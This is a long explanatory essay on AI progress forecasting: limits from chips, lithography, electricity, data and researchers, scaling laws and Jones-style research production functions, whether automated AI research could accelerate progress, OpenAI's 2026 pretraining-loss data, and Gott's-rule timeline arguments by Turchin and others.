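Such a shortage suggests that new chips will find paying users, which makes continued investment more likely. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans is more sceptical and calls the situation transitory, because the shortage in early 2026 came from sudden demand for essentially one use, software development, and at least a trillion dollars' worth of data centres is on the way. If AI developers then compete on price, revenue could fall short of expectations even while use keeps growing.

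Serving customers could also take chips away from training. *AI in 2030* argues that this is unlikely because developers can reduce the compute needed to serve customers by using more in training. Roughly, a model trained with ten times as much compute can give equally good answers with a tenth as much compute per answer. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving customers could offer the same service with 10 units for each, which is about a fifth of the original total. Heavy demand from customers therefore gives developers a reason to increase training compute too.

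### Training data

*AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens, while the datasets for language models grow 2.7× a year. If datasets kept growing at that rate from the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, they would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2028.

Developers have ways around this limit. Adding images, audio and video might multiply the public stock of data by ten or more, although it is unclear how much they improve a model's other abilities. Models can also produce their own training material by attempting problems with checkable answers. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data led to trillions of generated tokens. Generating data takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of text would increase demand for chips.

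### Chip factories and lithography machines

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. 80,000 Hours says that AI now uses about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, most of which went to mobile phones until recently. AI's share can therefore double only once more.

Computing power sold grows 2.5× a year, and if each chip improves by 30 percent a year, the number of chips grows about 1.9× a year. If TSMC's advanced capacity grew 20 percent a year, the formula for rising shares implies that AI would go from using half of it to using all of it in roughly 18 months, or by about spring 2028. Chip supply would start to limit AI's growth sooner, because phone makers would not give up all their chips. Building factories faster would delay this.

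New chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the company that makes the ones TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggests that even at maximum output, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 percent more efficient each year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 50 percent a year, compared with 3× to 5× a year recently. A 16-fold increase in compute takes two years at 4× a year, but almost seven at 1.5×.

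The 20 percent is an informed guess, which Todd bases on remarks by Dylan Patel, the head of a semiconductor research firm. Todd says it agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The growth of compute also depends on the assumed gains in chip efficiency. If chips improved by 49 percent a year, the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar, compute would grow about 80 percent a year. But some of that improvement may come from lower prices, which don't increase a factory's output. Physical limits on chip design are further away. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement, enough for about 15 years at 30 percent a year.

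### Electricity and building time

According to *AI in 2030*, the power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.1× a year and at that rate would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Very few power stations produce that much. Epoch thinks developers may struggle to arrange more than a few gigawatts by then, but they can divide a run among several sites, and solar panels with batteries or gas generators can supply power quickly without a grid connection.

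So far construction has kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3× a year). But Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, about 3 percent, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

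Electricity looks like a tighter constraint in the United States than worldwide. 80,000 Hours calculates that at current levels of sales, AI chips would use 4 percent or more of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40 percent or more. Epoch's *AI in 2030* projects that AI will use only 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. The two figures are compatible because much of the world's AI computing takes place in the United States and Epoch assumes growth of only 1.6× a year. If developers tried to keep growing at their fastest rate mainly in the United States, electricity would become a serious limit around 2029 or 2030.

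### Trained people

Estimates of how long the research workforce can keep growing are vague because there is no supply chain to examine. Todd expects growth to continue easily until the end of the decade and then probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. He presents this as his own reading of the evidence, not the result of a model.

The formula for rising shares gives similar dates. The invented but plausible figures used earlier were 5,000 people improving the leading models, growing 60 percent a year, in a field of 300,000 publishing researchers growing 25 percent a year. At those rates, the leading developers would employ a tenth of the field in about seven years, or in less than four if they doubled their research staff every year. A tenth may be close to the practical limit, since many people who publish on AI have neither the skills nor the wish to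 build language models.

AI labs can keep recruiting from physics, mathematics and software engineering. These fields have far more people, but research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, and each person can move into AI only once. Those most suited to AI research have probably moved first, so later recruits may need more training and contribute less. The contribution of each new recruit would therefore fall gradually, well before labs ran out of people to hire.

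Higher pay can speed up recruitment from other fields, but not training. More researchers also need more chips to run experiments that test their ideas. Todd points out that slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, so a chip shortage in 2029 would hold back research even if recruitment continued as before.

### Whether AI revenue could remove the limits

Todd also gives the main counterargument, which is that companies would spend enormous sums to end a shortage of lithography machines or power stations if it kept them from earning trillions of dollars in revenue. TSMC's capital expenditure over the last five years was $150 billion, less than what four cloud companies together spent in the third quarter of 2026. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price for it.

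Money would help with some limits much more than others. Several dates in the table are rough calculations from the figures above.

| Limit | When it might bind | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' cash flow | from late 2026 | bring in lenders and shareholders |
| Text written by people | 2026–2028 | pay for generated data |
| Length of training runs | 2027, or already | pay for more chips instead |
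| Advanced chip factories | about 2028 | build more, after a delay |
| Lithography machines | 2029 | expand production slowly |
| US electricity | 2029–2030 | build plants and pay higher prices |
| Leading developers' share of compute | about 2030 | nothing, unless total supply grows |
| Researchers | early 2030s | attract people from other fields |

Timing is the main difficulty. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled each year. If it grew at exactly 3× a year, it would reach $1 trillion in late 2028, too late to pay for factories and machines that have to be working in 2029. Someone would have to invest before the revenue arrived, as lenders did for Anthropic. TSMC and ASML could be left with idle factories if demand fell short, so they have reason to expand more cautiously than AI developers would like.

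The reply also assumes part of what the argument for early AGI is meant to show. 80,000 Hours thinks AI earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI already. If AI becomes that valuable by about 2028, its earnings could keep compute growing quickly into the 2030s. If it doesn't, investors will have less reason to pay for scarcer chips and power, and compute growth will probably slow to near the growth rate of chip production.

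## How much progress each increase in inputs buys

If growth in compute slows after 2028, AI progress will probably slow too. The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress each further doubling of compute brings and whether better research can compensate.

### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the whole text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Developers lower the loss in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

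Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the resources used in pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a small power of compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, reducing it by 11 percent. A second tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

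Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models at DeepMind:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, the sum of the other two terms shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.15), so ten times the compute reduces it by about 30 percent.

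At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, compute alone would remove about 22 percent of the avoidable loss each year. An avoidable loss of 0.30 would fall to 0.234, then 0.183, then 0.143. The yearly improvements shrink from 0.066 to 0.051 to 0.040, even though compute grows by the same factor each time.

Smaller reductions in loss don't necessarily mean less useful progress, because the last few percent of error in a program or a proof may decide whether it works at all. Scaling laws predict loss well, but they don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

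### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, adjusted for each test's difficulty. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Individual scores in another Epoch AI dataset fit the faster rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 eleven months later.

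Linear gains from exponential compute are what one would expect if capability depends on the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the statistical method behind the index, uses this relationship:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The constant *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. Multiplying compute by 5 adds the same number of points whether a company goes from 1,000 chips to 5,000 or from 100,000 to 500,000.

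This gives a rough idea of how much a chip shortage would slow progress. If all 14 points came from compute growing 5× a year, the index would rise by only 3.5 points a year if compute grew 1.5× a year instead. If half of them came from better algorithms, and those kept improving at the same rate, it would still rise by almost 9.

Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate did rise once, by 90 percent in April 2024, and that METR's measurements of time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October of that year. But within a few months, developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and let models use more compute for each answer. A separate Epoch AI analysis found no acceleration in one of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The speed-up may therefore have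 been largest on the kinds of task that developers trained for.

The acceleration also came to different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with programming, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have been slower to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. In that case, each company would have accelerated once, at different times, and the industry would not have accelerated twice.

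Real-world usefulness may not grow linearly even when the index does. In *TasteVal*, AI models' compute efficiency at choosing experiments doubled repeatedly while the index rose at a steady rate.

### The research production function

Economists describe how research effort turns into new technology with a research production function. The standard version comes from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

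d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^*φ*

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. For AI, *A* could be the efficiency of algorithms, so that a doubling of *A* halves the compute needed for the same result.
- *L* is research effort, such as the number of full-time researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for example because they duplicate each other's work.
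- *φ* (phi) is the effect of what researchers have already discovered. Old discoveries can provide tools for new ones, which raises *φ*, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(*φ* − 1)

If *φ* is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology improves, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Economists mean this when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. To keep the growth rate constant, *L*^*λ* has to rise exactly as fast as the last term falls, so:

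growth rate of *A* = *λ* × (growth rate of *L*) / (1 − *φ*)

Steady exponential progress therefore needs an exponentially growing workforce. With *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 0.5, a research workforce that grows 10 percent a year improves technology by 20 percent a year. If the workforce then stops growing, each doubling of *A* takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took one year, the next two would take 1.4 and 2 years, and the tenth would take over 22 years.

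### Chip density and other evidence on *φ*

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They studied Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. They measured research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By 2014, each doubling required over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

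Research effort in the industry thus grew by almost 7 percent a year to keep the same pace. With *λ* = 1, 1 − *φ* is about 0.07 / 0.35, or 0.2, so *φ* is about 0.8. Some of the spending went toward making chips cheaper or more reliable, so the effort needed for density alone may have grown more slowly.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and individual companies. Across the United States economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Their estimate of 1 − *φ* for the economy is about 3, which means that, for a given amount of progress, ideas became harder to find by far more than in chip design.

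Suppose algorithms become 3× as efficient each year. To keep this up, research effort would have to grow only about 25 percent a year if AI research were like chip design, but about 30-fold a year if it were like the whole economy. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown by roughly 50 to 100 percent a year, which puts AI between the two but much nearer to chip design, if people are the only input that matters.

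### Estimates of algorithmic progress

To apply the formula to AI, a forecaster needs to know how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three well-known estimates that agree closely. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about 4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a rate of about 3× a year from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

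The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price of running a finished model is a different quantity from the compute used to train one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead compares models within Meta's Llama families to find *k*, then works out how much of the remaining progress must come from better algorithms. For the first Llama family, *k* is 0.18 and *b* rises by 0.30 a year, so a year of better algorithms is worth e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5 times as much compute. The 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 10 times. Compute that grows 5× a year adds 0.29 a year on the same scale, almost the same as the 0.30 from better algorithms.

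Experiments on small models give a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times as efficient, or 1.9× a year.

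| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | training compute for a given performance | 2.8× |
| Amodei | informed guess | 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prices of open models | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | test scores of Llama models | 4× to 8× |
| Patel and Han | small models built from public recipes and data | 1.9× |

The largest models that Patel and Han trained used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4. They think better data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor material as well as good. They also argue that much of the research on models was meant to let developers use more compute at all. Training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and many well-known inventions fixed such problems without saving much compute on small models.

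### Researchers or larger experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the inventions it tested gave small gains that were the same at any scale. Together, these gains came to less than 10× and made up roughly a tenth of all the improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was the rebalancing of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

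Part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress therefore comes from larger training runs. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, researchers would have gained little from inventing the transformer. A slowdown in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms, so the estimate of almost 9 index points a year under a chip shortage may be too high.

The production function can also include the compute that researchers need for experiments, if research effort combines researchers *L* with experimental compute *K*:

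research effort = *L*^*a* · *K*^(1 − *a*)

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more progress depends on clever people rather than on running more and larger experiments. It is hard to estimate *a* from past progress because leading companies expanded their staff and their computing power together. Separating the two effects would require data on companies that gained many people but few chips, or the reverse, and such cases are scarce among frontier developers.

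The dispute matters because AI systems that can do researchers' work could speed up progress enormously even with no new chips if *a* is high, but most of those systems would be waiting for experiments to finish if it is low.

### When automated research would accelerate

Suppose AI systems took over all research on algorithms while the number of chips stayed fixed. (Current systems still do only part of this work.) Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research effort *L* would rise in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* in the production function gives:

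growth rate of *A* = *δ* · *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1)

If *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1, progress accelerates, because each improvement raises the growth rate. If the sum is less than 1, progress slows down. The condition for acceleration is usually written as *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) > 1, which means that doubling research effort must more than double the efficiency of algorithms.

The earlier example had *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 0.5, so *r* is 2. With a fixed human staff, each doubling took 1.41 times as long as the one before. With AI researchers that improve along with the algorithms, each would take 0.71 times as long as the one before, even though ideas are just as hard to find. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would in theory take less than three and a half years, though in reality some limit would stop them.

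Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate *r*, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The strongest argument for acceleration relies on such ratios. If algorithms improve 3× a year while the research staff doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density imply an *r* of about 5, so even the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find would exceed the threshold for acceleration. Patel and Han also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error.

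The main weakness of the ratio is that it leaves out experimental compute. The table uses invented but plausible figures, with algorithms improving 3× a year, research staff growing 1.6× and experimental compute growing 3×. The last column gives *r* when the chips are fixed, so only the researchers' share of the work can grow.

| Weight on researchers (*a*) | *r* if all inputs grow | *r* with fixed chips |
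|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

On these figures, progress accelerates only if researchers' work has a weight of more than about 64 percent. Nobody has measured this weight well enough to say whether it is above that threshold in AI research.

Another error comes from inventions that work better at large scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a new design saves only 10 percent of compute at the scale where researchers discover it but makes training 4× as efficient once runs are 1,000 times larger. Counting the full 4× inflates *r*, because a company with a fixed supply of chips could not enlarge its runs.

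Davidson argues that the error is small if companies measure progress over short periods. Suppose a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The gain from better algorithms looks like 3.3×. A fair test would run the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, where the gain might be 2.5×. That correction lowers *r* by about a quarter, which would make little difference to an *r* of 2 but would reduce an *r* of 1.3 to about 1. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the results of the fairer test.

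### Thorstad's case against

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI able to improve itself will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim that growth will accelerate over a long period is unusual and needs strong evidence, and that its supporters have offered too little.

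Thorstad uses Bloom and colleagues' result on chips to argue that improvements become harder to find as a field matures. That result alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because it shows only that *φ* is below 1, and the feedback condition with *λ* = 1 requires only that *φ* is above 0. The estimate for the whole economy supports Thorstad's argument better, since a 1 − *φ* of 3 means an *r* of about 0.3. But that estimate covers everything from farming to retail, and algorithms have improved much faster than those industries.

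Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Scaling laws and Epoch's index show a similar pattern. But acceleration requires only that research output grow fast enough. A few more points on an index could mean a small or a large increase in that output, so a forecaster would have to measure research output directly.

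Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because even very fast AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. Thorstad also points to physical limits on computing. And *r* could start above 1 and fall as researchers use up the best ideas. Progress would then accelerate through a few doublings before slowing. That could still fit several years of progress into one, without producing the unlimited growth that Thorstad criticises.

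### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

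A scaling law with steady growth in compute predicts the opposite, a slightly smaller drop each year. The data therefore fit poorly with the expectation that progress will slow smoothly as the field matures. But returns may still be diminishing, because a production function with *φ* below 1 also allows a burst of progress when inputs surge or when researchers fix a problem that had held them back.

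OpenAI seems to have had such a problem. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and now below 0.8. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The slow early trend is therefore a drop followed by a long plateau. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once.

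A rough calculation with the 2020 scaling law supports this. During the plateau, OpenAI's loss fell as if effective compute were growing about 1.6× a year, far below the frontier trend, and in 2026 it fell as if the growth were about 40×. Over the four years, the drop from 0.99 to 0.8 corresponds to growth of about 3× a year, less than the 5× growth in frontier training compute alone. The law's exponent comes from web text and older models, so these figures could be well off for OpenAI's code, but they suggest that the plateau was at least as unusual as the drop that followed.

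Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

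Measurement error could also explain part of the acceleration. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. OpenAI's test sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this with 19 open reasoning models and found similar results whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

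Another possible cause of the acceleration is AI's own contribution to research, the cause that matters most for the feedback condition. The loss data can't separate this contribution from catching up. OpenAI considers it conceivable that an avalanche of advances in pretraining will come "as soon as 2027", in which case the larger effect would come after the acceleration in the data.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, and attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that among open models with equal loss, scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open models overall.

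This may explain why neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index sped up in 2026 along with the improvement in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a tentative proposal from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that this skill can improve while loss stays the same. The best score can also come from any company, so a developer catching up with its rivals need not change the trend. To find out whether returns to research improved in 2026, forecasters would need OpenAI to publish each model's loss and the compute and research effort behind it.

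## Probability arguments from the amount of research done so far

Some forecasters estimate the probability of AGI from how much AI research has been done without producing it, rather than from how much progress each increase in inputs brings. In 2015 Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, used this approach to estimate a 50 percent chance of AGI within five years. In 2021 Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used a related method and estimated a chance of about 8 percent by 2036. Turchin and Davidson disagree about how to measure research and how difficult people should have expected AGI to be before research began.

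### Gott's rule

Turchin's 2015 argument uses a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's life. A random moment has a 75 percent chance of falling after the first quarter of a lifetime. If his visit fell after the first quarter, the Wall would last at most 32 years, four times its age at the time. Gott was therefore 75 percent confident that it would be gone by 1993, and it came down in 1989.

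If something has already lasted *a* years, and the present is a random moment in its life, then:

P(it ends within *t* years) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

For the Wall, this is 24 / (8 + 24), or 75 percent. The formula gives a 50 percent chance that a thing will last at least as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander gives the same advice about trends nobody understands. The formula also gives a 95 percent chance that the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. Gott applied the rule to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and got a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

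Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reported a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day that paper appeared. The 95 percent interval was right for 94.55 percent of them, with one case still undecided. These intervals are very wide: for a leader who has been in office for four years, the interval runs from about five more weeks to 156 more years. The test shows that the rule works for a large batch of cases picked on an arbitrary date, but a forecaster often knows more about a single case than its age. A commenter on Turchin's post used the rule to estimate when various companies would have a 75 percent chance of being gone, and got 2069 for Google and 2135 for Microsoft. Another replied that there was no plausible reason to expect Microsoft to outlast Google.

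### Research volume in place of years

In *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, Turchin first applied the rule to calendar time. He dated the start of AI research to 1950, which made the field 65 years old and gave it a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal by 2080. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 1,300 years.

He then measured the field's age by the amount of research done. This version of the argument considers a random piece of all the AI research people will ever do, rather than a random year. Because the field has grown so much, most of that research comes late, so a random piece is probably close to the end.

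Suppose the total amount of research so far doubles every *T* years. After *t* more years, it is 2^(*t*/*T*) times today's total. Research ends within that time if today's total is at least 1/2^(*t*/*T*) of the final one. If today's share of the final total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then:

P(the process ends within *t* years) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Turchin estimated the doubling time *T* from publication counts. The number of AI papers at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50 percent every five years until 2010, a doubling time of about 8.5 years. He considered doubling times of five to ten years and used five because of the recent boom in neural networks. From this he got a 50 percent chance of AI by 2020 and a 95 percent chance within 15 to 20 years, and concluded that AI would "almost certainly" arrive before 2035. The formula gives 95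 percent after 21.6 years, slightly later than his range.

| Doubling time of total research | 50% chance by | 95% chance by | Chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2020 | 2037 | 78% |
| 8.5 years | 2024 | 2052 | 59% |
| 10 years | 2025 | 2058 | 53% |

By the end of 2026, AGI had not arrived and AI research had not ended. With a doubling time of five years, the formula gave that outcome a 22 percent chance, so the outcome hardly refutes the argument. But the formula's yearly chance stays at 12.9 percent for as long as research keeps doubling every five years, however long the wait has been, so a forecaster in 2026 gets even odds by 2031, just as Turchin got even odds by 2020. If the forecaster applies the rule to calendar years instead, each year without either event makes the expected wait longer.

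Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, repeated the argument with different figures. By 2018 the field was 67 years old, which puts the 50 percent date at 2085. The number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, so he divided 67 by ten and got about seven years, or 2025. He called this "just a speculation". His main aim was to find the earliest date worth preparing for, not the most likely one. In the preface to the 2021 version, he acknowledged that some of his earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had failed.

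### Why a forecaster is not a random sample

Turchin listed several flaws himself. He had not picked his moment at random, and he was not an AI researcher, so he could not be a random member of that group.

People usually ask when AI will arrive because something has prompted them, so the time at which they ask isn't random. Turchin, for example, wrote during a boom in neural networks, which was part of his reason for choosing a short doubling time. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a tongue-in-cheek post, illustrates the problem. It counts 44 earlier mentions of a related argument on the website LessWrong over 16 years, and uses Gott's rule to predict that the mentions will stop around 2041. It then bars readers from repeating the calculation in their replies, because replies are "clearly not randomly sampled in time".

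It is hard to say which way the timing of a forecast biases it. Turchin argued that the number of people who know this kind of reasoning had grown much larger, with interest doubling every five to ten years, so anyone who uses it probably lives near the end of the research effort. But if booms in AI research prompt people to make these forecasts, and there are many booms before the research succeeds, a forecaster may be near the start of one of them.

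The rule would also have failed badly in the past. AI publications doubled at least six times between 1965 and 1995, so someone who applied it in 1965 would have given the field at most a 1 in 64 chance of lasting until 1995. A defender can reply that researchers in 1965 did only a tiny part of all AI research, and that the rule will be wrong for such early observers. Whenever research ends, half of it will have taken place during the last doubling, so the rule is right on average over all the research ever done. But a forecaster who knows the date and what current systems can and cannot do has much better information than someone who knows only that they are somewhere in the sequence of research.

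Commenters in a later thread, *greatest lower bound for agi*, pointed out that the argument needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for how much research AGI would take, assigned before looking at how much people have done. If we are at a random position in the research and the final total is *N*, the chance of being at any particular point is proportional to 1/*N*. To get Gott's rule, the prior must also be proportional to 1/*N*, so that the total is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/*N*², so the probability that the final total exceeds *x* times today's is 1/*x*. Anyone with evidence about how hard AGI is should use a different prior and will get a different answer.

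Another commenter in that thread objected that the argument "proves too much", because it gives about the same date for the end of anything that began in the last century. A reader of the 2015 post had already made a similar objection, pointing out that Gott's rule gave a 75 percent chance that someone would fix the problems of the EmDrive, a proposed space engine that uses no propellant, by 2057. Turchin answered that the rule should work where people are making a clear effort to build something physically possible. This restriction is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of the technology, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

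The choice of unit matters even more, and Gott's rule doesn't specify which one to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* discusses an argument that we should not expect to live at a special time, because a human lifetime is such a small part of human history. A century is 0.033 percent of 300,000 years. But if we count scientists instead of years, the present lifetime looks very special, because Price estimated that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now. When Turchin switched from years to publications, the 50 percent date moved from 2080 to 2020.

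### Why an end to growth need not mean AGI

Even a random observer could conclude only that exponential growth in AI research will end, not what will end it. A commenter on the 2015 post suggested restating the conclusion as a 95 percent chance that exponential growth in human AI research will have stopped by 2035. AGI could stop it, but so could a lack of resources, proof that AGI is impossible, or researchers moving to something more exciting. Turchin agreed that other endings were possible and added a global catastrophe.

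To turn this into a forecast of AGI, we have to multiply by the probability that the process ends in success. If that probability is one half, Turchin's 50 percent chance by 2020 becomes 25 percent. The restated prediction could also come true without AGI, because shortages of chips, money or trained people may slow the growth in AI's inputs around 2030.

A slowdown would also push the dates back. Under the rule, there is a 95 percent chance that the final amount of research will be less than 20 times the amount done by 2015. If the total had kept doubling every five years, it would have passed that level in about 2037. If annual research had stopped growing in 2020, the total would not have passed that level until about 2085.

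### Turchin's crucial-idea argument

Turchin's 2021 paper also contains an argument that does not depend on random observers. It starts from a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that AGI still requires one crucial idea, not better hardware. If every researcher has the same small chance of finding that idea each year, the chance of somebody finding it in a given year is proportional to the number of researchers.

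Turchin collected several figures on how fast that number was growing:

- The number of students enrolled in machine-learning courses at major universities grew about tenfold from 2007 to 2017, or 26 percent a year.
- The number of AI papers grew ninefold from 1996 to 2017, or 11 percent a year.
- The creator of Keras, a software library for neural networks, estimated that the number of neural-network researchers had gone from 10,000 in 2015 to one million by 2018.
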